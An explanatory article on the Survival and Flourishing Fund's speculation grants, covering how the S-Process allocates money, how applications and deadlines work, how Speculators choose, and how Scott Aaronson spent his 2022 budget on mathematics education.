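# Speculation grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

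## What speculation grants are and why the fund began them

A speculation grant is a quick grant that one person can approve alone, before a slower group review of the same application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has offered these grants since 2022. SFF gathers funding applications, recruits people to evaluate them and recommends to donors where to give. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Many of its recommendations are for groups that work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, but it has also recommended charities that work on food security, animal communication and longevity.

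SFF helps donors, whom it calls Funders, allocate their money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, has been the main Funder since the beginning. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him for the main round of 2026, but Tallinn alone pays for speculation grants. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established SFF with Tallinn's support in 2019. It started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch had co-founded and Tallinn had funded.

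SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" and does not pay out grants. Most speculation grants to charities come from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which legally owns the money and makes grants on the advice of others. Grants to companies go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which SFF describes as a public benefit corporation with Tallinn as its primary client. SFF first opened applications to companies in its *Application Announcement* for the second round of 2023. A small board runs SFF: Critch, SFC's chief executive Ethan Ashkie, and a software engineer who co-founded the knowledge-sharing site Arbital.

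### The main round

SFF chooses grants mainly through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators called Recommenders read the applications and discuss them over several meetings. There were twelve Recommenders in 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For each application, a Recommender states a marginal value function rather than voting yes or no. The function specifies how much each further dollar to that organisation is worth. The value normally falls as the sum grows, since an organisation tends to spend its first dollars on what it needs most.

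The software turns such statements into grants by sending each dollar where the Recommender values it most. Suppose it has $250,000 to place for a Recommender who rates the first dollar to organisation X at 1, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The same Recommender rates the first dollar to organisation Y at 0.6, falling in a straight line to zero at $300,000. X gets the first $160,000, because up to that point its next dollar is worth more than 0.6. The software then splits the remaining $90,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same at both organisations. X ends up with $200,000 and Y with $50,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth 0.5.

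In a real round, several Recommenders direct money at once, often to the same organisations. Oliver Habryka helped build the S-Process and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, he explained that Recommenders therefore have to state their values over a wide range of sums, because a colleague may fund their favourite first and push their own money further down their list. This also means an application can get money without majority support, as long as one keen Recommender backs it and the Funder gives that person enough money to direct.

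The Funder makes that last decision after the Recommenders have done their work. The forum post *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open* quotes SFF's description of the process, in which Funders specify functions for deferring to each Recommender, much as Recommenders do for applications. The software can then simulate any number of ways to delegate. A Funder can see which grants an extra million dollars would produce, and can still cut the total or withdraw. Habryka thinks it is valuable for the Funder to move last, partly because this discourages Recommenders from ranking a good organisation low in the expectation that someone else will pay for it. A Funder who reads the reasoning can respond by routing less money through a Recommender who does this.

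### Why the round is slow

SFF estimates that a round takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of recommendations. In its plan for 2026, applications to the Main Round closed on 22 April, recommendations were to follow in September, and the money was to go out between then and the end of the year. Part of that time is spent reading applications. Habryka complained to Chen that SFF wants every Recommender to read every application, but SFF's written rule is that Recommenders must at least skim each application that has a speculation grant and need not evaluate it fully. Even skimming takes a lot of time, since the Main Round of 2026 ended in more than a hundred grants and the Recommenders had to look at the unsuccessful applications too. After the announcement, a charity typically waits about 20 business days for its money, and checks by the donor-advised fund can add one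 to three months.

The frequency of rounds matters as much as their length. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, then one general round and a small round for AI hardware safeguards in 2024. SFF has held one general round a year since, plus three themed rounds in 2026. The sums grew from $1.82 million in the first round of 2020 to about $21 million in each round of 2023. The 2024 general round came to $19.86 million, about as much as one of the two rounds in 2023. The Main Round of 2026 reached $63.64 million.

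The fund moved to one round a year two years after speculation grants began, so the move cannot have been the original reason for them. Even with two rounds in 2022, a charity that needed money quickly could face a long wait. Applications for the first round closed on 28 February, with money due by the end of June. The second closed on 30 August, with money due by the end of November, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*. A charity that ran short of cash on 1 March could apply late, though the evaluators had no duty to consider late applications, or it could wait nine months. The wait is longer with annual rounds. If the 2027 round follows the 2026 calendar, a charity that missed the April 2026 deadline will wait about a year and a half for money from a main round.

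### The programme of 2022

SFF and Tallinn began the programme by choosing about 20 volunteers, then called Speculation Grantors and now Speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* puts their combined budget at about $4 million, or about $200,000 each. On 20 January 2022, one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), wrote in his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had invited him to join and to direct the same amount. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million between them.

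Critch and Habryka designed the process and the software for it. Their reason, as far as SFF or Habryka has stated it, was speed. In *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, the fund presents the grants as suited to needs that are somewhat time-sensitive and cannot wait a few months for the next round. Habryka told Chen that the whole point was to free grantees from depending on the S-Process and its "very slow turnaround time". He has since become a critic of SFF, and his organisation now runs another funding platform, Lightcone Commons, which grew partly out of his work with Critch and SFC. That gives him a motive to stress how slow SFF is, but his account of what speculation grants were for agrees with SFF's.

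While rounds still ran twice a year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) posted a notice about the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good with their money and careers. SFF had received numerous emails from organisations that wanted expedited funding, and it had never announced the programme there. The budget had already risen to about $10 million by then, so the notice is evidence of a need that SFF continued to meet, but not of why it created the programme.

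At first, speculation grants offered a useful but modest gain in speed. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, applicants who asked by 21 February could receive up to $200,000 from each volunteer who approved them, possibly within a week of the request. SFF expected to make most decisions by 7 March and send most of the money by 7 April, about twelve weeks before the main round's end-of-June date. Those twelve weeks could matter a good deal to an organisation that had to make payroll or hire someone in April. For the second round of 2022, the planned lead was only about seven weeks.

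Critch and Habryka made speculation grants fast by letting one person release the money without waiting for a group to agree. Applicants still fill in the full application, whereas other fast grant programmes often save time by asking for less. The Recommenders evaluate the application in the next round as they would any other, except that some of the money has already been spent. Their judgement then affects how much the person who made the grant may direct in future.

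The drawback is that the grants depend on individual taste. SFF warned in its 2022 announcement that they might not align with its long-term vision, because individuals rather than a committee had selected them. Aaronson, for example, used his blog post to ask readers to suggest small, little-known charities. He listed mathematics education for gifted children and the conservation of endangered species among his interests, and said he did not plan to focus on AI risk because other people at SFF already covered it well. He also hoped the post would attract applicants whom other Speculators or the main round might fund. The 24 grants in SFF's first public list, worth about $1.7 million, include $190,000 to the Language Model Safety Fund, $30,000 to a mathematics circle in Eugene, Oregon, and $20,000 to a cave exploration society.

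### From request to settlement

SFF explains the process with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, and an imaginary applicant, the Beta Institute. Beta submits one application form, which serves as both a request for a speculation grant and an entry for the next round. Alice, who has a budget of $200,000, reads the request and recommends a $50,000 grant. SFF arranges the grant with Tallinn's money, and Alice's budget drops to $150,000. SFF also records the $50,000 as an advance to Beta and opens an impact future, its name for the record of a speculation grant that still awaits evaluation. Beta's application then goes through the S-Process with all the others. If the round results in a recommendation of $120,000 for Beta, Tallinn gives the remaining $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, Beta keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more. At settlement, the last step, SFF converts the Recommenders'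 valuation of Alice's grant into an addition to her budget, scaled by a total that Tallinn chooses. In this example, SFF adds $99,000, bringing her budget to $249,000.

Alice never owns any of this money. Her budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and SFF describes it as a measure of how far it plans to listen to her suggestions. Aaronson first told his readers that Tallinn was "giving me $200,000 to distribute", then added further down that he would only be advising SFF. SFF may decline a Speculator's recommendation, and its own recommendations to Tallinn are non-binding. It also reserves the right to change the settlement procedure if problems appear.

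SFF has used this discretion on a large scale at least once. In 2026, according to Habryka, it blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations partway through a round. He said about 25 organisations had in effect been told to expect the money, and he guessed the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million.

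## Applying for a grant and entering the main round

The Beta Institute, an example used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), could apply for money only if it were an organisation that SFF can recommend for funding. Under SFF's 2026 rules, it would have to be a charity or a company. A charity can be in any country that the United States does not treat as an adversary. It needs its own charity status or a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on a project's behalf. A company must already be incorporated, have a company bank account and normally be based in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. SFF may be able to recommend money to companies elsewhere, but possibly on stricter terms, such as a firmer commitment to open-source development.

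Individuals cannot apply alone, so an independent researcher must reach an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. People with connections in the field seem to manage this easily, but a newcomer has to persuade a sponsor as well as SFF. SFF's 2025 list of recipients names the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the charity that receives their money. Chen told Habryka that many people he knew had asked Manifund to sponsor them in the most recent round.

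Universities and other large organisations may submit several applications, as long as each comes from a distinct project with its own plan. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, appears twice in the 2025 list, once for its AI strategy team and once for a team that studies worldviews. By default, every recipient must release the resulting intellectual property openly. SFF makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, as with the design of components meant to reveal tampering.

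### One form for two requests

Applicants use the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which stays open all year and covers both the speculation grant and the next round. Those applying to one of the three themed rounds of 2026 (climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment) also fill in a supplement.

Applicants can also flag their application on the form for the Freedom Track or the Fairness Track. SFF has run these two panels, each with three Recommenders, alongside the six-person Main Track since 2024. The Freedom Track looks especially for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track for work that uses AI to empower the disempowered. A flag draws attention to an application, but all three panels can evaluate every eligible application in the Main Round.

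Applicants can also ask to be considered for a matching pledge, a promise by the Funder to match outside donations up to a set sum. In 2025, the first year of these pledges, applicants who agreed to receive some of their funding as a matching pledge got a boost, because the evaluation software factored in the outside money they would have to raise.

SFF then emails the applicant an identification number and a link for editing the answers. In the blog post *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), an applicant wrote that this link had transformed the experience. The applicant submitted early, heard from a Main Track Recommender that the project description was too abstract, and rewrote it before the deadline. The editable form helped, but the Recommender's comment was more useful, and most applicants probably do not get one. SFF itself does not offer feedback at this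 stage.

### Deadlines and the two extra weeks

Each round has an application deadline. For a grant to count for that round, a Speculator must approve it no later than two weeks after that deadline.

| 2026 round | Application deadline | Last day for a Speculator to approve | Recommendations expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Round | 22 April | 6 May | September |
| Climate change | 10 June | 24 June | By the end of November |
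| Animal welfare | 24 June | 8 July | By the end of November |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | 8 July | 22 July | By the end of November |

The extra two weeks after the application deadline let Speculators see every application before they commit the last of their money. An organisation that applies on the final evening gives them only those two weeks to notice it. SFF advises applying early and says the chance of approval is generally best while a round is open. On that advice, the best time to apply is soon after SFF announces a round.

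When Speculators approve a request, they also say which round should consider it. A Speculator who thinks an applicant would do better in a themed round can send the application there, even if the applicant asked for the Main Round. The choice could matter a good deal, because the rounds have separate Recommenders and SFF planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the Main Round but only $2 million to $4 million in each themed round.

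SFF automatically moves a late application to the next round, but the application can still receive a speculation grant in the meantime. Suppose an organisation submitted its form on 23 April 2026, one day late. A Speculator could approve $50,000 for it in May, and SFF would arrange the payment as usual, but no Recommender would evaluate the application until the following round. An organisation that applied on time but won a Speculator's approval only after 6 May also waits for the next round. It keeps the grant, which guarantees it a place in that round.

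Organisations that don't receive a grant find out after the approval deadline. Their requests stay open, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says there is a small chance of later approval, but it suggests that a new application after the current round will be more visible to Speculators. SFF gives no feedback to applicants it has not recommended for funding, so an organisation that fails to enter the main round has to guess whether Speculators disliked the project, disliked the application or never read it closely.

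### What the round adds to a speculation grant

The deduction in the Beta example follows a general formula. If an organisation has received Y dollars in speculation grants and the round recommends a total of Z dollars, the further recommendation is

max(0, Z − Y).

The organisation therefore ends up with Y + max(0, Z − Y), which is the larger of Y and Z. The 2025 round includes examples of both outcomes.

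The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, had a speculation grant of $95,000. The round recommended a total of $2,035,000, which included the speculation grant, so the further recommendation was $1,940,000. The speculation grant let the organisation have part of the money sooner but did not increase the total. Of the further recommendation, $500,000 was a matching pledge, which the organisation could collect only if it raised the same amount from other donors by 30 June 2026.

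The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity, by contrast, had received $433,911 in speculation grants, more than the $289,000 the Recommenders thought it should have. Z − Y was therefore −$144,911, so the round added nothing, and the charity kept the full amount of its speculation grants.

If an organisation's speculation grants exceed its recommendation in the main round, SFF does not carry the excess forward as a debt. SFF says in its description of the programme that it marks the deduction as settled after the round, and the published figures support this. In 2024, the Effective Institutions Project had $210,000 in speculation grants and a recommendation of $145,000, an excess of $65,000. A year later, its recommendation was $378,000. SFF deducted only the new speculation grant of $20,000, not the earlier $65,000, and offered the remaining $358,000 as a matching pledge.

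A speculation grant sets a minimum for the total an applicant receives. It cannot reduce that total unless it somehow lowers the Recommenders' opinion of the organisation. SFF does warn that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt the reputations of the organisation and the Speculator who backed it. When a Speculator awards more than the round does, Tallinn bears the financial cost.

### How the grant became an entry requirement

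Until 2024, an organisation that was in no hurry could skip speculation grants, apply to the main round and wait. SFF's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum had presented speculation grants only as a way to get money sooner.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* first required applicants to submit a speculation grant request, and have a Speculator approve it, to be eligible for the round. SFF would discard applications that came without a request. Under the 2026 rules, a speculation grant is still the only way to guarantee an application a place.

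Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that an application needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to reach the main round, unless someone actively asked for it to be considered. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, was a Recommender in 2021 and 2024 and has also been a Speculator.

SFF's announcements for 2024 and 2026 mention no minimum, so the $10,000 figure depends on Mowshowitz's account. The published lists fit that figure well. No recipient in the 2024 or 2025 list has a speculation grant below $10,000. In 2024, 21 of the 71 recipients with speculation grants had exactly $10,000, and 19 had exactly $20,000.

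Many of these small grants seem intended to get an organisation into the main round. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had a speculation grant of $10,000 in 2024 and then a main-round recommendation of $522,000. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, had $10,000 and then a recommendation of $520,000. Organisations that could absorb half a million dollars probably had no urgent need that $10,000 would meet. More likely, a Speculator wanted the Recommenders to consider them and gave the minimum needed to ensure it. Grants of exactly $10,000 were rarer in 2025, when 7 of 82 recipients with speculation grants had one.

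Getting an applicant into the main round costs a Speculator little. A $10,000 grant uses 2% of an average budget of around $500,000, and some or all of that may come back at settlement. An applicant needs only one willing Speculator out of about 40. Even so, Mowshowitz called the requirement "a strong quality filter" and said it had greatly raised the average quality of applications in the main round.

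He was well placed to judge, because Speculators see both failed and successful requests. His comparison between rounds is weaker evidence, because he was comparing 2024 with 2021 and the field had changed a great deal in between. There were more than twice as many applications, and almost every organisation wanted to expand. He named the filter as only one reason for the improvement.

The applicant who praised the editable form also thought it helpful that Recommenders can see from an early grant that someone knowledgeable has already vetted the project. But once nearly all applications have such a grant, a Recommender learns little from an approval alone. The amount and the Speculator's identity might still be informative.

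### Why SFF may have made the rule

SFF introduced the requirement in 2024 without giving a reason for it. Its instructions to Recommenders did explain the skimming rule, saying that Recommenders' time "is a finite resource". They also let Recommenders ignore applications without a speculation grant. The same reasoning would support the entry requirement, which also limits what Recommenders must read.

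Mowshowitz reports that even after the filter, he had well over 100 charities to evaluate and no more time than in 2021. The formal commitment was three or four meetings of three hours each, plus reading and research in between. He compared the work to blitz chess. For most organisations, he read the application once, looked at a few of the links and decided that the chance of funding was low.

SFF probably filters applications to save the Recommenders time, though this is an inference. If another 100 applications reached the twelve Recommenders and each spent ten minutes on every one, the panel would spend 200 more hours on them. The filter shifts most of that work to the Speculators, who are more numerous and have already read the requests.

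The rule also gives SFF's board more influence over the main round. When SFF blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, Habryka described the result as delayed money and did not say that the organisations had lost their places in the round. But an applicant whose speculation grant is never approved can now lose its evaluation as well as the quick money.

### Entry without a grant

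An application without a speculation grant can enter the round only if a Recommender whitelists it, which SFF says is rare. The application must have arrived on time and must not have been eligible for an earlier round. The practice may have been looser in 2024, since Mowshowitz wrote that Recommenders could also consider late applications, although SFF's own announcement for that year ruled them out.

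SFF says that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a speculation grant, so exceptions are rare. The figure doesn't cover applications that were never evaluated. SFF submits the request for a speculation grant automatically, but a Speculator still has to approve it. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, is therefore wrong to say that speculation grants are "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants".

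The two shares can differ widely. Suppose that 400 organisations apply, Speculators approve grants for 120 of them, and Recommenders whitelist 4 more. The round then evaluates 124 applications, of which 120 (97%) have a speculation grant, but only 30% of all applicants received one. SFF's figure would be high in any year when whitelisting was rare, however strict the Speculators were. Applicants therefore can't use it to estimate their chance of approval, and SFF declines to advise them on that question.

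The exceptions are more common among the organisations that win money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recipients, of which 9, or 11%, had no speculation grant. In the 2025 list, 6 of 88, or 7%, had none. These figures are consistent with the 95% figure because the groups differ. A Recommender has little reason to whitelist an application unless they are inclined to fund it, so whitelisted applications should succeed more often than the rest.

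If "past rounds" means the two rounds since the requirement began, the lists also allow a rough check of the figure. They contain 15 recipients without a speculation grant. For these to be less than 5% of all evaluated applications, the two rounds must have evaluated more than 300 applications in total. That is plausible given Mowshowitz's "well over 100" for 2024 alone, but few whitelisted applications could then have won nothing.

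The Fairness Track backed eight of the nine exceptions in 2024. These eight include university groups at Brown, Berkeley, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt, as well as the AI Objectives Institute and the legal campaign group Foxglove. Together they account for $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the Fairness Track recommended that year. The ninth, History Lab at Columbia University, received its $27,000 only through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages the views of all the human evaluators.

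More than four-fifths of the Fairness Track's money went to applications that no Speculator had funded. If SFF had applied the entry requirement without exceptions, the Fairness Recommenders could not have made most of their preferred grants. The 2024 Speculators may have had different tastes from the new panel and passed over work that it valued. Alternatively, the Fairness Recommenders may have invited these groups to apply, as SFF allows, and the groups may never have had much contact with Speculators. SFF's list does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

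The pattern had disappeared by 2025. Of that year's six exceptions, only the Civic AI Security Program received any Fairness Track money, and that was $5,000 out of $600,000. A change in who the Speculators were may have contributed. By February 2025, SFF's public list of Speculators included Irene Solaiman, a Fairness Track Recommender in both years, and Bálint Gyevnár, who joined that track in 2025. The list does not show when they became Speculators, so this is only a possible cause. Still, the change suggests that the choice of Speculators now affects which applications the Recommenders see, as well as which organisations receive quick money.

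### Complaints about the form

Habryka complained to Chen that applicants must explain why they need money quickly, even if they are in no hurry, or lose their chance at the main round. He said this "doesn't make sense". A Recommender made the same objection in the forum post *SFF is very suboptimal*.

The question about urgency dates from a time when speed was the only reason to request a speculation grant, and it doesn't suit a form that everyone must complete. An organisation with two years of savings must either admit that it could wait, and worry that this will count against it, or invent some urgency. If many applicants invent it, Speculators will find it harder to spot those who are about to run out of money. The $10,000 grants to Longview and Tarbell suggest that Speculators do not insist on a pressing need, but applicants cannot easily know that.

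Habryka also objected to the number of forms, saying that applicants had to give their answers in three of them, partly in a Google Doc, and could lose a grant by forgetting something. This closely matches the 2024 procedure. Applicants first had to finish a long-form application, because the rolling application required a link to it. Submitting the rolling application gave them an identification number, which they needed for a third form, the speculation grant request. By February 2025, SFF was telling applicants that the rolling application alone would file both requests. Habryka was speaking in 2026, so at least this part of his complaint seems out of date.

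The merger does not seem to have made the form easy. Chen had just applied on behalf of Manifund and another organisation, Mox, and he called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. His work at Manifund gives him plenty to compare it with. He liked that SFF's grants are unrestricted and that speculation grants arrive relatively quickly. But even Chen had not realised that a good project applying at that moment might get, say, $50,000 straight away, so many other applicants are probably unaware of it too.

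*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a Recommender, calls the form exceptionally long and annoying by the standards of other funders, and says it wastes time and keeps some promising projects from applying at all. The claim about deterred projects cannot be checked against SFF's lists, because organisations that gave up on the form do not appear in them. It is plausible for small groups with nobody to spare for paperwork, which are also the groups most likely to need money quickly.

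SFF has defended the principle behind the long form, though not its details. It tells applicants, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less", because the Recommenders will still evaluate the full application after the grant. Asking for a shorter request first, and the full form only after a Speculator had shown interest, would save unsuccessful applicants much of the work. But it would also give Speculators less information, and an organisation that already had its money might be slow to supply the rest.

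Habryka's own platform, Lightcone Commons, has a lighter application process than SFF's. Applicants submit only the basic case for funding them and can update it at any time. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have never applied. Habryka told Chen that he had been trying to fix SFF's application for years without success.

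## Choosing which requests to fund

About 40 people, called Speculators, decide which applicants get quick grants. According to SFF, Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisors picks each Speculator. Speculators can stay anonymous, but by February 2025, 18 had let SFF publish their names. They include Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Six of the 18 also give an email address, so applicants can write to them directly.

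Most of the named Speculators are known for their work on AI. This could matter for the themed rounds, because SFF has no specialised Speculators for climate change or animal welfare, though some of the anonymous ones may know those fields. SFF tells Speculators to review applications as they normally would, but to remember that the new rounds and tracks might fund proposals that earlier rounds would have rejected.

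The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says the typical budget is $400,000 and the average is around $500,000. Both figures can be right if a few Speculators have much larger budgets. For example, 30 Speculators with $400,000 and ten with $800,000 would average $500,000. The average had already risen from $200,000 to about $500,000 by the end of 2022, when *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, SFF's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported some 20 people sharing $10 million. The programme has since doubled in size by adding Speculators, while the average budget has stayed about the same.

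### Deciding alone

A Speculator can approve a request without anyone else's agreement, but SFF expects them to notify the other Speculators. SFF says that approvals balance its mission, Tallinn's philanthropic priorities and the Speculator's own reasoning, which leaves a lot of room for personal judgement. When a reader questioned one of Aaronson's interests in 2022, he replied that neither Tallinn nor SFF had restricted his spending beyond the rules in his post. The main rule was that recipients had to be registered charities in the United States or the United Kingdom.

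A commenter on SFF's forum notice worried that this freedom would lead to the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them determines what happens, even if everyone else thinks the action is harmful. Suppose each of 40 Speculators has a 2% chance of misjudging a harmful project and funding it. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

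1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

With 20 Speculators, the chance that at least one funds a bad project would be about 33%. The real risk is probably lower, because people who share information and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. But adding Speculators still makes it more likely that someone will fund a bad project. It also gives a good but unusual project more chances to find a backer.

Notifying the others is a weak safeguard if the decision has already been made. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) can also refuse to facilitate a grant, which is a stronger safeguard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says a refusal is most likely when SFC thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026, SFC asked a panel of outside organisations for a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants. These may have included the advocacy grants that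 Habryka said SFF had blocked. The panel's opinions do not bind SFC, although early messages to Speculators wrongly suggested that the panel could veto grants. SFC typically tells Speculators the number of positive and negative opinions.

The panel can warn a Speculator about risks that an outsider would miss. But the panel's members work in the same fields as the applicants and may compete with them for money. SFC recruited the members from organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety, which has received speculation grants. SFC does not tell Speculators how each organisation responded, so a Speculator cannot discount a rival's opinion.

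SFF's public pages contain no conflict-of-interest rule for approving speculation grants. There may be one in the "Speculator Instructions and FAQ", which SFF mentions but does not seem to have published. Recommenders in the main round have had to declare their conflicts and could not fund organisations with which they had one. A similar rule for Speculators would be useful, because some of them run projects that seek money from SFF. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was on the public list of Speculators in 2025, and his research group at the University of Louisville received a $100,000 speculation grant in 2022. SFF does not say when he became a Speculator or who approved that grant, so there is no basis for concluding that he approved it.

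### Approving at once or waiting

A Speculator can approve a request within about a week or wait to compare all the applicants. An early decision helps an organisation that is about to miss payroll, but waiting helps the Speculator spend a limited budget well. SFF adds money back only after a round, so a Speculator with $400,000 who approves four $100,000 grants in January has nothing left for a better applicant in April.

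Waiting can also save a Speculator money if someone else funds the applicant first. But if several Speculators like the same organisation and each waits for another to fund it, the organisation may hear nothing until the deadline. The duty to notify doesn't prevent this, because it covers decisions, not intentions. Long delays of this kind are probably uncommon, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month.

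Whether to fund a request immediately or compare it with others first depends mostly on how much harm a delay would do. A Speculator can use the form's question about urgency to identify the urgent requests, fund those immediately, and compare the others later.

### Giving a little or a lot

A Speculator with $400,000 could get 40 organisations into the main round with grants of $10,000, the apparent minimum for entry, or give four organisations $100,000 each. A small grant makes sense when an organisation looks promising but the Speculator doesn't have time to investigate it properly. The Recommenders can then look into it and recommend a much larger sum.

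A large grant makes sense when the organisation has to spend the money before the round ends, or when the Speculator expects the Recommenders to give too little. Otherwise, it only makes part of the round's money arrive sooner.

### Following the round or following one's own judgement

SFF tells Speculators that the best way to increase their budgets is to fund what the next round will value highly. But it allows them to spend some or all of their money on things the round "is unlikely to value".

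Speculators have good reasons to follow the round besides a bigger budget. Several Recommenders who compare all the applications may notice problems that one person would miss. Tallinn also relies on them to direct his money. But their preferences are hard to predict because SFF changes the panel each time. Some Speculators have an advantage because they also serve as Recommenders. Five of the nine Recommenders named in SFF's announcement for 2025 were on the public list of Speculators. A Speculator can also choose a more suitable panel, for instance by sending an animal charity to the animal welfare round.

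Speculators who follow their own judgement have more effect on which organisations get funded. If the round would have given an organisation nothing, the speculation grant is the only money it gets, so the choice matters more, whether it is good or bad. A Speculator who knows a small field well may also understand an applicant better than a Recommender who has more than a hundred other applications to read.

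Speculators sometimes give more than the round would. In one round that distributed $21.29 million, speculation grants and a grant by Tallinn to MIT exceeded the S-Process recommendations by $2.51 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. SFF did not say how much of the excess came from Speculators. Some of it may reflect disagreement about how much an organisation needed rather than whether to fund it.

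### How Scott Aaronson spent $200,000

Aaronson's grants are the best-documented example of how a Speculator chose. On 20 January 2022, he gave his blog's readers a week to suggest charities, in as little as one paragraph. He promised to commit money to the ones he chose if they then applied to SFF, passed its checks and had not already received money from another Speculator. He received more than twenty pitches, compared the candidates and, on 4 February, announced nine grants in *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!*. The grants used his entire budget.

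| Programme | Grant | Purpose or work supported |
|---|---|---|
| Canada/USA Mathcamp | $57,000 | COVID testing so that the camp could meet in person |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | Expansion of an Ethiopian coding programme to Jamaica |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | A public magnet school in rural Maine |
| Eugene Math Circle | $30,000 | Another year of classes in Oregon after a funding cut |
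| Summer Science Program | $13,000 | Research by high-school students |
| MISE Foundation | $10,000 | Mathematics enrichment in Ghana |
| Number Champions | $10,000 | Individual coaching for children in the United Kingdom |
| Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics (BEAM) | $10,000 | Summer programmes for underserved students |
| Powderhouse | $10,000 | A new school in Somerville, Massachusetts |

Aaronson had listed several other interests, including climate change and pandemics. He decided to spend everything on school-age science and mathematics only after reading the pitches. He admitted that climate change, pandemics and poverty were higher priorities, and said he could not confidently dismiss his friends' view that AI was the most important of all. But he had spent much of his career in mathematics and computer science education, and thought he could tell good programmes from bad ones.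 He also expected the people running small programmes to care enough about $20,000 to complete SFF's application, while a large global health charity might not notice the money.

Aaronson's expertise is a good reason to trust his choice among maths camps, but a weaker reason to fund maths camps over pandemic preparedness, because knowing which camps are good doesn't show how much camps matter. He also wanted to make a public statement against California's plans to cut back advanced mathematics in schools. In the priorities he had published at the time, Tallinn put existential risk first and listed education among the causes he would probably pass on, but he let Aaronson spend the whole $200,000 on it.

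Small grants could make a large difference to some of these programmes. A former student of the Maine school told Aaronson that it had about 130 students and had recently celebrated beating a $12,000 fundraising goal. Aaronson gave it two and a half times that amount. The grant to the Eugene Math Circle kept it running for another year. BEAM's need was less urgent, as its director, Dan Zaharopol, wrote that it was "not immediately cash starved" and that publicity and validation would help more than the money. A Speculator was willing to fund an organisation that could have waited, even in the first weeks of speculation grants.

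Aaronson also had personal ties to some recipients. He had attended Mathcamp at 15 and later lectured there, and a friend of his was involved with AddisCoder. When a reader suggested that donors might avoid giving to friends or to places they came from, Aaronson replied that such connections were often why someone knew a programme was good. He said 43.5% of the money had gone to programmes he already knew. That share is $87,000, which equals the combined grants to Mathcamp and AddisCoder.

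His openness also attracted more money. Later that year, Aaronson explained in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that representatives of a family foundation had read about the grants and asked for his advice on giving away another $250,000. He reported that the donor, the Packard Foundation, gave $225,000 to PROMYS, a summer maths camp, and $30,000 to AddisCoder. An anonymous Speculator could hardly have attracted this donation, because the foundation would not have known whom to ask.

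### The 2022 grant list

Eight of Aaronson's nine grants match entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2022. Two of the eight seem to be listed under parent charities, with Mathcamp's $57,000 under the Mathematics Foundation of America and BEAM's $10,000 under the Art of Problem Solving Initiative. The ninth grant, to Powderhouse, is not on the list. Powderhouse may never have completed the application, or SFF may have found a problem, but neither SFF nor Aaronson has explained why it is missing.

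The eight grants total $190,000. They make up a third of the 24 grants on the list but 11% of the $1.705 million. The other 16 went to 12 organisations and were mostly larger. Eight grants on the list were for $100,000 or more, and together they account for 72% of the money. The largest was $250,000 to Silent Cry, Inc. The median grant was $40,000.

An organization could still receive a grant after one Speculator rejected it. A reader suggested the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, and Aaronson answered that he would want a strong argument for the value of its work. It was not among his nine grants, but it appears on SFF's list with $50,000.

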